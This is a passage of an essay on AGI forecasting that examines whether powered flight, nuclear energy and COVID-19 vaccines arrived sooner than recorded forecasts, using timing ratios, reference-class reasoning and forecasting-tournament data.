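# Technologies that arrived sooner than forecast, and what they imply for AGI forecasts

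## The argument from past hype and the counterexamples to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as AGI and when it will arrive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heads of the leading AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Many generalist forecasters, who predict wars and elections as well as technology, have put AGI decades away.

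Skeptics of near-term AGI argue partly from the record of other technologies. Heavily promoted technologies usually arrive later than their promoters say, and AGI has been heavily promoted. Critics of this argument cite powered flight, nuclear energy, the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and smartphones as technologies that came sooner than people expected. These examples weaken the argument only if the technologies did beat the forecasts made for them and such cases are common enough to change the odds. It also matters whether forecasters had already taken them into account.

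### The argument

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Heavily promoted technologies tend to arrive later than their promoters say.
2. AGI is a heavily promoted technology.
3. So a forecaster should take the promoters' dates for AGI and move them later.

An *overhype prior* is a forecaster's belief, before looking at the details of a technology, that its promoters' dates are probably too early. The usual examples of overhype are fusion power and self-driving cars. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha expected fusion power within two decades. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) points out that several big car makers promised self-driving cars for 2021 and failed to deliver them.

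Forecasters do make this argument. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest held in 2022, teams wrote down the reasons for their forecasts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the reasons that concern AI. One team wrote that "more often than not predictions of the future tend to be wildly optimistic". Members of another team weighed the impressive models of the previous year or two against some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. Driverless cars also came up, with the suggestion that the first 90% of such a problem takes about 10% of the work, which would explain why quick early progress leads people to expect the finish too soon. A mechanism like this strengthens the argument considerably, because without one there is no obvious reason why a pattern in fusion reactors should carry over to software.

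The argument gives a reason to expect AGI later than promoters predict, but no estimate of how much later. Suppose a promoter predicts AGI in ten years. Someone who thinks the actual wait is usually 20% longer than promoters predict will expect it in twelve years, and someone who thinks it is usually five times as long will expect it in fifty. Both can accept every step above. The argument also applies only to promoters' dates. A forecaster who has worked out a date from, say, the growth of computing power has no obvious reason to add a delay for hype.

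### Reference classes and what goes into them

The argument from past hype relies on a respectable method called the *outside view*. A forecaster taking the outside view starts from a *base rate* and only then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a *reference class*, a set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to guide the forecast. The *inside view* starts from the details of the new case, such as the plan, the people and the steps still to take.

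The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the distinction with Amos Tversky, illustrated it with a textbook he was helping to write. His team expected to finish in about two years. When he asked one member how comparable teams had fared, the man recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years to finish the book.

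Sceptics place AGI in the class of heavily promoted technologies. If nine in ten of those arrived later than their promoters predicted, a forecaster should start out 90% sure that the promoters' dates for AGI are too early.

The counterargument is that people put fusion and driverless cars in this class because they had disappointed. A class assembled that way has a 100% base rate of disappointment, however often hyped technologies actually disappoint. The word "hype" adds to the bias because people rarely keep calling a technology overhyped once it has delivered, so successes drop out of the class without anyone deciding to remove them. One XPT team partly conceded the point, writing that past predictions had generally been too optimistic about the pace of progress, though "this is not always the case".

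The list of counterexamples has the same fault in the opposite direction. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why people who foresee a technology so often get its date wrong, attributes these errors partly to survivorship bias, because people remember the companies that succeeded and forget the many predecessors that tried the same idea too soon. Flight and AlphaFold come to mind because they worked. The five famous cases show that promoted technologies don't always arrive late, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't show how often such technologies are late. Estimating that frequency requires a set of technologies chosen without regard to outcome, such as every technology for which a particular survey recorded a dated forecast.

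The same essay gives the example of virtual reality, which engineers foresaw in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. They were right that it would come. Cases like this support the overhype prior as a reason to forecast later dates, but they are much weaker evidence that a technology will never arrive.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made an older version of the counterargument in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He collected confident denials by eminent people and sorted them into two kinds. A *failure of nerve* occurs when an expert has all the necessary facts but won't accept the conclusion they lead to. Clarke's examples included denials about powered flight. A *failure of imagination* occurs when the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the expert doesn't allow that it might exist. Here his examples included nuclear energy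 and the philosopher Auguste Comte's 1835 claim that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Within about thirty years, astronomers were working out the composition of stars from their light.

The two failures need different remedies. A forecaster can guard against the first by extending existing trends and accepting the result, however odd it looks. That would not have helped Comte, who could only have left more room for surprises, which can delay a technology as well as hasten it. Clarke's collection is also no better a sample than the sceptics' list, because he chose his experts for having been wrong. Most of them denied that something was possible at all, so it is hard to work out how much earlier than forecast it came.

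### Measuring how early

An *early arrival*, in the sense that matters for this argument, is a technology that met a stated criterion before the date given in a forecast that someone recorded beforehand. The *timing ratio* measures how early or late it was:

timing ratio = (date of arrival − date of forecast) ÷ (forecast date of arrival − date of forecast)

In an invented example, an engineer forecasts in January 2000 that electric airliners will carry paying passengers in January 2020, a wait of twenty years. If they do so in January 2015, the ratio of actual to forecast wait is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, which is early. If they do so in January 2030, it is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5, which is late. But if a colleague had forecast in January 2012 that they would do so in January 2014, the January 2015 arrival would have a ratio of 3 ÷ 2 against her forecast, making it late by hers and early by the engineer's.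 The ratio depends on the forecast as well as the arrival date, so the claim that a technology came early is incomplete unless it includes whose forecast the technology beat.

The geometric mean is a better average for these ratios than the ordinary mean, because an early arrival can lower a ratio only as far as zero, while a late one can raise it without limit. If one technology took half the forecast wait and another took double, the ordinary mean is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to arrive late. The geometric mean (the square root of 0.5 × 2) is 1, which correctly shows no tendency either way.

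Leaving out technologies that have not arrived yet makes the whole class look earlier, relative to forecasts, than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares XPT forecasts for 2024 with the outcome. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments) expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Both technologies are late, but until each reaches the forecast level, we can calculate only a minimum for its timing ratio, which rises every year.

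The forecast has to be on record because memory is unreliable. After something happens, people can easily say that nobody saw it coming, or that everybody did. Allyn-Feuer, for instance, reports writing in June 2020 that COVID-19 vaccines would probably be in large-scale use by late 2020, so by his forecast they arrived on time.

A claim that a technology is impossible can't be used to measure how far off a forecast's timing was. "Never" implies an infinite wait, so the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait is zero whether the technology appears the next year or a century later. The expert was wrong about whether it would come, but the size of the timing error is undefined. "Not within fifty years" is more useful because it sets a minimum forecast wait. If the technology arrives after ten years, the ratio is below 0.2.

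Careful forecasters give a range of dates with a median, the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. If their medians were perfectly judged, about half of all technologies would arrive before the median date, so good forecasting produces some early arrivals. The overhype prior implies that technologies arrive before the dates their promoters give much less than half the time, and a handful of early arrivals does not contradict that.

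### Four events that people call arrival

People use "arrival" for at least four events: the first demonstration, success on an agreed benchmark, regulatory approval, and mass adoption. Decades can separate them. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair saw a working videophone, and *Timing Technology* gives a first-person account of watching, with some surprise, as a relative made an ordinary video call on her phone in 2012. Anyone who compares a forecast of mass adoption with the date of the first demonstration will wrongly conclude that the technology arrived early.

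Whether driverless cars, the favourite example of a late technology, were in fact late depends on what counts as arrival. The car makers missed their 2021 target, but Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Driverless cars were therefore on time if arrival means a first commercial service, though they are late if it means being part of most people's daily travel.

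The same holds for AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reserve "transformative AGI" for systems that do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and are already at work on a large scale. They say that a superhuman but expensive AGI would not qualify. Their estimate of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is therefore compatible with someone demonstrating AGI well before then.

A short wait is also different from a wait shorter than forecast. Smartphones spread very fast once they caught on, but one observer quoted in *Timing Technology* had expected them to take off in mid-2004 and was disappointed repeatedly before they did. Conversely, a technology that takes thirty years to develop is slow to arrive, but still early if its engineers had expected it to take forty. The wait for AGI is already long if counted from the beginnings of AI research some 75 years ago, but AGI could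 still arrive earlier than most of the forecasts on record.

### The two forecasting projects

Much of the evidence on how forecasters think about AGI comes from two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of them specialists in AI and others in fields such as biological or nuclear risk. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for volunteers, promised questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups of their own kind, and then in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. One question asked when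 a single AI system would first do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out
- answer questions across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, and they gave bonuses for persuasive written rationales. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for such scoring where feedback comes slowly. The drawback here is that if most participants share a prior that AI is overhyped, a participant who thinks the prior mistaken earns little by dropping it.

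The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked its members five or six questions roughly every month since June 2025, and panelists also write rationales. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and further rewards depend on proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly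 non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists then named the year in which they expected that agreement, assuming it happens. The resulting median year leaves out the chance that AGI never arrives, so it will be earlier than the answer the same people would give if they included that chance.

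## What experts said before powered flight and nuclear energy

Nobody surveyed experts about powered flight or nuclear energy before they arrived. The evidence that they came early consists of remarks that a few people published at the time or later remembered making. Only one of the remarks below includes a probability, and only two include a number of years. The timing ratio is undefined where the speaker gave no date.

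| Who and when | Remark | Forecast wait | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Kelvin, physicist, 1896 | No faith in any flight except ballooning | None given | Undefined |
| Wilbur Wright, inventor, 1901 | Men would not fly for fifty years | At least 50 years | 0.04 or less |
| Simon Newcomb, astronomer, 1901 and 1903 | Flight needs a new scientific discovery | None given | Undefined |
| *New York Times*, October 1903 | A working machine might take one to ten million years | 1 to 10 million years | 0.0000002 or less |
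| Ernest Rutherford, physicist, 1933 | Energy from atoms is "moonshine" | None given | Undefined |
| Enrico Fermi, physicist, 1939 | A nuclear chain reaction is a "remote possibility", about 10% | None given | Undefined |

### Powered flight

In 1901, by his own account, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers were flying two years later, a twenty-fifth of the time he had allowed (a timing ratio of 0.04). Wilbur recalled the forecast in Paris on 5 November 1908, when the Aéro-Club de France gave him its gold medal, and said the experience had made him give up making predictions.

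The *New York Times* made its forecast while mocking Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had spent five years preparing a piloted flying machine. On 7 October 1903 the machine fell into the Potomac River right after launch. Two days later an editorial suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce one that really flew in "from one million to ten million years". That same day, Orville wrote in his diary that he and Wilbur had started assembling their machine, which flew 69 days later, on 17 December. The ratio in the table takes the editorial literally, but its figure was sarcastic rather than a real estimate. The writer's serious opinion was that Langley should spend his time on something else, and Langley's machine did fail again on 8 December.

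Newcomb is the most useful of the sceptics because he gave reasons. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), he argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Each square foot of wing then has to carry twice the load, so small machines have the advantage. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer, that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that a machine for even one man required "some new metal or some new force".

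The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to enlarged copies of a single design. Newcomb admitted this in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), after Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb also pictured a flat wing and a steam or electric engine. The Wrights used curved wings and a light petrol engine, and needed no new metal or force.

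His other argument was an outside view. He pointed out that mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle before proving that it can't be done. He wrote that, as an almost universal rule, people solve a problem that defeated their predecessors only after discovering something those predecessors had never conceived of. He also answered the objection that the nineteenth century had produced many wonders and more would follow. He replied that the wonders that came, such as the railway and the telephone, were not the ones people had spent centuries wishing for.

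Newcomb's argument against flight has the same form as the argument from past hype. He grouped flight with problems that people had long tried and failed to solve. Some of these were geometrical problems that are provably insoluble, which made them poor guides to an engineering problem. He chose the others because nobody had solved them yet, just as people who argue from past hype now choose fusion and driverless cars.

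Newcomb denied less than people usually remember. He allowed that the twentieth century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird, but he ruled out a practicable machine that would fly people long distances using known materials, machinery and forces. The Wrights' longest flight in December 1903, about 260 metres, was too short to refute him. Wilbur's flight of about 24 miles in October 1905 arguably did, yet Newcomb's denial appeared again the following year in *Side-lights on Astronomy*. Newcomb explains in the preface that the chapter was largely a reprint. He also had little chance to know better. According to Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, the brothers' secrecy led many people to doubt their claims until Wilbur flew in France in 1908. Newcomb accepted the news that year. When Harry Atwood flew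 from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened with Newcomb's denial as a cautionary tale.

Kelvin's best-known line, "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", is usually dated 1895 and quoted without a source. In *The Wright Flyer*, an online forum contributor called Mr. Miskatonic tried to trace Kelvin's remarks on flight and found a source for only one, a letter. *Lord Kelvin citáty*, a Czech collection of quotations, dates the letter to 8 December 1896 and identifies the recipient as Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, who had invited Kelvin to join the Aeronautical Society. In the text that Quotewise reproduces, Kelvin replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". According to the University of Houston, the society had shrunk to three members before Baden-Powell began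 rebuilding it. The letter is good evidence that an eminent physicist thought flight a waste of time, but in it Kelvin neither calls flight impossible nor forecasts when it might arrive.

The people who were building machines were more hopeful. The inventor Hiram Maxim recalled that when he began experimenting, few people thought a large heavier-than-air machine would ever lift itself off the ground. His own machine did rise from its track, as Newcomb acknowledged. In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute, who later advised the Wrights, reported that he had brought two methods of automatic balancing "to a probable success" in his gliders and planned to test a third. As early as August 1891, a newspaper article, *War and Aerial Ships*, quoted the mechanical expert J. Elfreth Watkins, who thought the speed of future flying machines depended only on the size of the propeller and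 how fast it turned.

None of these remarks includes a date, so they don't yield a timing ratio either. The builders' actions are more informative. Langley tried to launch a man into the air in October 1903, so he presumably expected flight then, and it came ten weeks later. Maxim had tested his machine about nine years before Langley's attempt. Failure could also turn hopeful people into sceptics. In his obituary *Wilbur Wright*, Brewer (1912) complained that men of science had habitually attempted flight first and then declared it unattainable.

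So flight came early by the sceptics' forecasts, and on time or late by the builders'. The overhype prior concerns only promoters' dates, and nothing here shows that flight beat those. The English engineer George Cayley had drawn an aeroplane with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, 104 years before the Wrights flew. Most people who worked on the problem during that century were too optimistic if they expected to see it solved. (How far a century of failure should have lowered the odds for the following year is a separate calculation.)

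### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Physicists could then break up nuclei only by firing particles at them. Most particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, then saw a way round this. If a nucleus of some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two neutrons would set off two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. The experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron, and after 80 doublings the reaction would have reached more than a trillion trillion nuclei. Szilard knew of no element that would sustain such a chain reaction until after chemists in Berlin discovered, at the end of 1938, that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them.

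Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but nuclear fission, which proved him wrong, was discovered five years later. Clarke therefore counted nuclear energy among failures of imagination. How wrong Rutherford was also depends on what counts as arrival. Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, nine years after the remark. The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened only in 1954, so a listener in 1933 who took "moonshine" to mean "not for twenty years" would have been right about electricity.

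In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". When someone asked what he meant, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi was estimating the probability that a chain reaction was possible at all. He didn't say when one would happen, so his remark can't show that nuclear energy came sooner than he forecast.

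A second remark by Fermi would be better evidence, if he made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reports that about a year after the first remark, Fermi thought net power from fission, if possible, was fifty years away. Measured to the Chicago reactor, the ratio would be 2 ÷ 50, the same as Wilbur Wright's. But Yudkowsky admits that he didn't keep the citation, and we can't use a forecast that nobody can find.

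### The conclusions that three writers drew

Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He was answering people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was visibly close. He argued that no sign would ever be clear enough for everyone to agree on it, and he used flight and nuclear energy as his main historical evidence.

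Major technologies, Yudkowsky argues, very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people who go on to build them. When an expert says "fifty years", he is usually reporting that he can't see how to do the thing. That feeling is much the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. Outsiders are in a worse position, because progress depends on what the best-informed team knows, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. In late 1942 most physicists could have thought nuclear energy a distant prospect while the reactor was already running under a Chicago sports ground. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky reads "moonshine" this way, as the remark of a man who had to split his atoms laboriously and forgot that his successors might not. (He describes it as a remark about fission, which nobody had discovered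 in 1933.)

He claims that hardly anyone can confidently predict timing more than a year or two ahead, but he doesn't conclude that AGI is near. He grants that people who said flight was decades away were right when it was decades away. If he is right, neither an expert's "fifty years" nor a promoter's "five years" deserves much weight, and the cases are a reason to widen the range of dates in an AGI forecast but not to move it earlier.

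Within days, zabuni (2017), a reader on the forum MetaFilter, asked whether AI hadn't had "the exact opposite problem", since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than zabuni had been alive. This objection expresses the overhype prior. Yudkowsky can reply that wrong optimists don't make the pessimists right, but zabuni's example comes from AI itself, while Yudkowsky's come from aircraft and reactors.

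The computer scientist Stuart Russell also used Fermi's remark to make a similar point. Yudkowsky credits Russell with another argument, which doesn't rely on history: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start preparing today. The philosopher Toby Ord cited Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright in *The Precipice* (2020), and concluded that a confident denial by an eminent scientist is a reason to doubt a technology, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it".

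These conclusions need different amounts of evidence. Russell's conclusion holds even if AGI is thirty years away and everyone knows it. Ord's requires only that denials are sometimes wrong, because even a small chance of a catastrophe is worth guarding against. A few examples can't support Yudkowsky's claim that technologies "very often" seem decades away just before they arrive, because that is a claim about frequency.

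### Aird's objections

Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) is the fullest criticism of the cases, though Aird largely agrees with the conclusions. It goes through the cases one at a time, often using Ord's own footnotes, and finds each less clear than it first looks. Readers who replied strongly challenged him on several points.

Aird observes that the only evidence for Wilbur Wright's remark is his own account seven years later, in a speech that the story made more impressive. Wilbur might have invented it or misremembered it in a way that improved it. He might also have said exactly those words in a moment of frustration, without meaning them as a forecast. That last reading fits the circumstances, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they carried on anyway. In a 1909 deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's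 *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur described "our own growing belief" from 1899 onwards that people might learn to fly. Even a sincere remark to his brother is poor evidence about the forecasts that experts publish.

One reader correctly objected that Aird had only speculated here and had no evidence that the story was anything other than what it seemed. But the ratio of 0.04 depends entirely on the remark having been a real forecast, which a single remembered sentence can't establish. Aird also checked two quotations from a list of famous denials of flight that Yudkowsky had linked to. He could substantiate the first, but the second turned up only on pages of inspirational sayings, much as Kelvin's "impossible" does.

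Ord writes in his main text that Szilard discovered the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy, which makes Rutherford look absurdly unlucky. He adds in a footnote that the dismissal had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to disprove it, and that historians dispute both the exact date and how much Szilard had worked out. Aird thought Rutherford's failed prediction was less surprising given that it had prompted the discovery. A reader replied that this made matters worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that effect, and because the public should trust confident denials even less if they tend to provoke people into refuting them. Aird mostly accepted this.

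The same footnote mentions a suggestion that Rutherford already suspected atomic energy could have military uses and was trying to discourage interest in it. Ord says that even then the public shouldn't have believed him. But Aird seems right that the case would then be relevant only to experts who have a motive for hiding what they think.

The dispute over Fermi's forecast is about what ten percent means. If a forecaster is well calibrated, one in ten of the events he calls ten percent likely will happen, and Aird suggests that the chain reaction may simply have been one of those. Suppose instead that Fermi was badly calibrated, and that half the things he called ten percent likely happened. The chain reaction's success was then five times as probable as it would have been if he was well calibrated (50% against 10%), which counts modestly against him. But writers retell the remark because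 the reaction worked. If uranium had turned out to be useless, hardly anyone would now know that Fermi had given the reaction a ten percent chance, so its success is almost no evidence about his calibration.

Readers made two replies that don't depend on how well calibrated the experts were. The first was that an expert who says "remote" and means ten percent misleads listeners as badly as one who is mistaken. Aird agreed that this was a real failure, but one of communication that asking for a number can often fix. The second was that Fermi, three or four years before he built the reactor, thought a chain reaction was more likely impossible than possible. However well calibrated he was, he lacked the information that would have settled the question.

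Yudkowsky had also pointed out that most people learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replied that the bomb was a secret wartime project, so the public's surprise is not evidence about research that companies and universities publish. Not everyone was surprised, since Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear programmes and Soviet leaders knew about the American one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances for the research group AI Impacts, replied that the comparison depends on how open AI research will be when the decisive advances come. He thought the research would quite likely be closed by then. In that case outsiders might again have little warning, although they could still extrapolate if progress was gradual.

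Another reader objected to the whole exercise because almost any failed prediction has some peculiarity, so a critic who can choose the excuse afterwards can discount all of them. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to enthusiasts who can choose which predictions count as failures. Setting the scoring rules before looking at the results addresses both problems.

### Selection and the missing rate

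Even if Ord and Yudkowsky's versions of these stories were all accurate, the way the stories were selected would limit what anyone could infer from them. Ord, Russell and Yudkowsky all drew on the same four cases, and Aird guesses that they got them from one another or from a common source. The stories also circulate among people with no interest in AI. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes the unsourced Kelvin line, the newspaper's forecast of a million years and Wilbur's forecast of fifty, all chosen because they were wrong.

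Aird compares two extreme cases, one in which experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time and one in which they are right 1% of the time. If four forecasts drawn at random had all failed, that would be decisive evidence for the second case, because it would happen about 96% of the time in that case and about once in a hundred million draws in the first. But an author who searches, say, 1,000 recorded forecasts for failures will find about ten even if experts are right 99% of the time, and he needs only four. A short list of failures is therefore almost equally likely to exist in either case.

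The record is also biased because collectors look for remarks from the last few years before the Wrights flew. Imagine a sceptic who announced every year, from Cayley's drawing in 1799 until 1903, that flight was fifty years away. His predicted dates would have been too early up to 1852 and too late from 1854 onwards, so he would have been too optimistic about as often as he was too pessimistic. Someone who collected only his last few remarks would find only pessimistic ones.

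Aird tentatively suggests that if three careful authors keep using the same imperfect examples, clear ones may be hard to find. He hadn't searched for others, so this is only weak evidence.

One reader defended small samples by arguing that weighing a single sweet is very informative to someone with no idea whether sweets weigh a tenth of a gram or a kilogram. Aird accepted the principle but answered that the sweet has to be drawn from the packet at random. Still, one good example, even if it wasn't chosen at random, should change the mind of a reader who believes that eminent scientists are never wrong about such things, and Ord's argument requires no more than that. Rutherford is a good enough example, and so is Newcomb, who published his denial along with his reasons.

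Kokotajlo made the best attempt to estimate a rate from these cases. He argued that hand-picked examples can be useful if they come from a small set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, including aircraft and nuclear weapons, then at least 2 in 100 took almost the whole world by surprise, and the next one has at least a 2% chance of doing the same. He thought the two might belong in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%. Hand-picking the examples matters less here because finding more surprises could only raise the figure. Aird conceded that he hadn't thought of this and that the most important technologies are the ones that matter for AGI.

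However, the minimum is reliable only if the two cases are, and it depends heavily on where the list stops, which Kokotajlo said he had no principled way of deciding. Even if 10% of the advances were surprises, most promoted technologies could still arrive late. A list of important advances also leaves out fusion power and everything else that people forecast and are still waiting for, so it can't show how often technologies arrive earlier than forecast.

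## Forecasts of when a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive

The evidence on COVID-19 vaccines is much better than that on flight and nuclear energy, because several groups of forecasters published dates and probabilities in advance for events that anyone could later check. The vaccines arrived in roughly half the time most of these forecasters expected. Compared with the dates US officials gave, the first vaccines were roughly on time and mass vaccination began late.

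### The superforecasters' 9%

Good Judgment, a company that Tetlock co-founded, sells forecasts by superforecasters. The charity Open Philanthropy paid for it to make some of its pandemic forecasts public, and one of them became the subject of Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). The question, as Bloomberg Businessweek gives it, was when "enough doses of FDA-approved Covid-19 vaccine(s) to inoculate 25 million people" would "be distributed in the United States". (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, is the US medicines regulator.)

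On 18 May 2020 the superforecasters saw a 51% chance that this would happen in April 2022 or later, if at all. A week later they were more hopeful:

- 9% by 31 March 2021
- 34% by 30 September 2021
- 63% by 31 March 2022
- 37% after that, or never

Their median date on 25 May was therefore between October 2021 and March 2022. If the probability rose steadily over those six months, it passed 50% in early January 2022.

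The date of the event depends on how many doses 25 million people required. When Good Judgment later asked the same question about 100 million and 200 million people, its rules counted emergency authorisation as approval and doubled the number of doses if a vaccine needed two. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines both needed two, so by the same rules the threshold was 50 million doses. Reuters reported on 1 February 2021 that the total distributed was just short of that on Sunday 31 January. By the following Wednesday it was 55.9 million, according to Reuters' *57.4 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines distributed, 35.2 million administered* (2021).

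If we take 2 February as the date, the actual wait from 25 May was 253 days. The forecast wait was about 593 days, so the timing ratio is 0.43. The ratio would be 0.51 if the median were at the start of its six-month range, and 0.37 if it were at the end. For the forecast of 18 May, the ratio is at most 0.38.

Like Fermi's ten percent, a 9% forecast isn't refuted when the event happens. But this forecast is better evidence than Fermi's remark, since Bloomberg Businessweek reported it eight months before anyone knew the answer. It was also a poor forecast by Good Judgment's own yardstick, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a complete miss scores 2. Over the four periods listed above, the forecast of 25 May scores 1.11. Someone who knew nothing and gave each period 25% would have scored 0.75. (Good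 Judgment averages its scores over the whole life of a question, so the later and better forecasts would have improved the final result.)

The same forecasters did well on other pandemic questions. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviews nine forecasts about reopening, such as when professional baseball would resume, and eight of them scored below 0.2. The review doesn't score the vaccine question. Good Judgment's superforecasters worked on more than 40 pandemic questions, and even excellent forecasters will miss badly on a few of that many. The vaccine did arrive earlier than forecast, but the forecast became famous partly because it missed.

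### What vaccine specialists expected

Specialists made similar mistakes. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, surveyed 28 vaccine experts, most of them Canadian academics, with a median of 25 years' experience. The survey ran from 23 June to 5 July 2020. The experts gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for each of three milestones, which Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020) lists:

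- A trial with at least 5,000 participants would report results in March 2021, or in December 2020 at the soonest.
- People at highest risk would be able to get a vaccine in March or April 2021, or in February 2021 at the soonest.
- The general public would be able to get one in September or October 2021, or in June 2021 at the soonest.

All three happened before the soonest date. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced their first large-trial results on 9 November 2020. US hospitals began vaccinating their staff on 14 December, and by 19 April 2021 every US state had opened vaccination to all adults. So the experts' best guesses were too late and their ranges too narrow, although the three misses are hardly independent, because an early trial result makes the later steps happen earlier too. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its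 vaccine worked, and a 30% chance that the first widely used vaccine would receive the FDA's most serious safety warning, but neither happened.

Members of the public did about as well. In *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to about 2,000 Americans and Canadians. The respondents' median dates for a publicly available vaccine were August 2021 in the US and September 2021 in Canada, slightly earlier than the experts'. About 43% of the Americans gave a date before the experts' soonest one, and a vaccine did arrive before then. Their answers are weak evidence of insight, though, because the 43% includes people who believed a vaccine was already available. Doctors in general were more pessimistic. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey published in August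 2020, 23% expected that there would never be a useful vaccine.

The most detailed forecasts come from McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu's *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, which the journal *Vaccine* published in 2022 under a slightly different title. They surveyed ten specialists in vaccines and infectious disease and eleven trained forecasters monthly from June to September 2020. The forecasters came from the top 1% of about 15,000 users of the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, only about fourteen people answered each survey.

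Each participant drew a probability curve over the possible dates by combining up to five bell-shaped curves. They worked without seeing one another's answers for the first five days of each survey, and could then revise their own after seeing the group's. To pool the answers, McAndrew and his colleagues took the plain average of all the curves:

pooled probability of a date = (sum of the participants' probabilities for that date) ÷ (number of participants)

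Pooling the participants' probability curves shows their disagreement, which would be lost by averaging the dates they think most likely. If half the group is sure of December and the other half is sure of June, the pooled curve peaks in those two months and not in March, the average date. One badly mistaken participant also can't move the result far.

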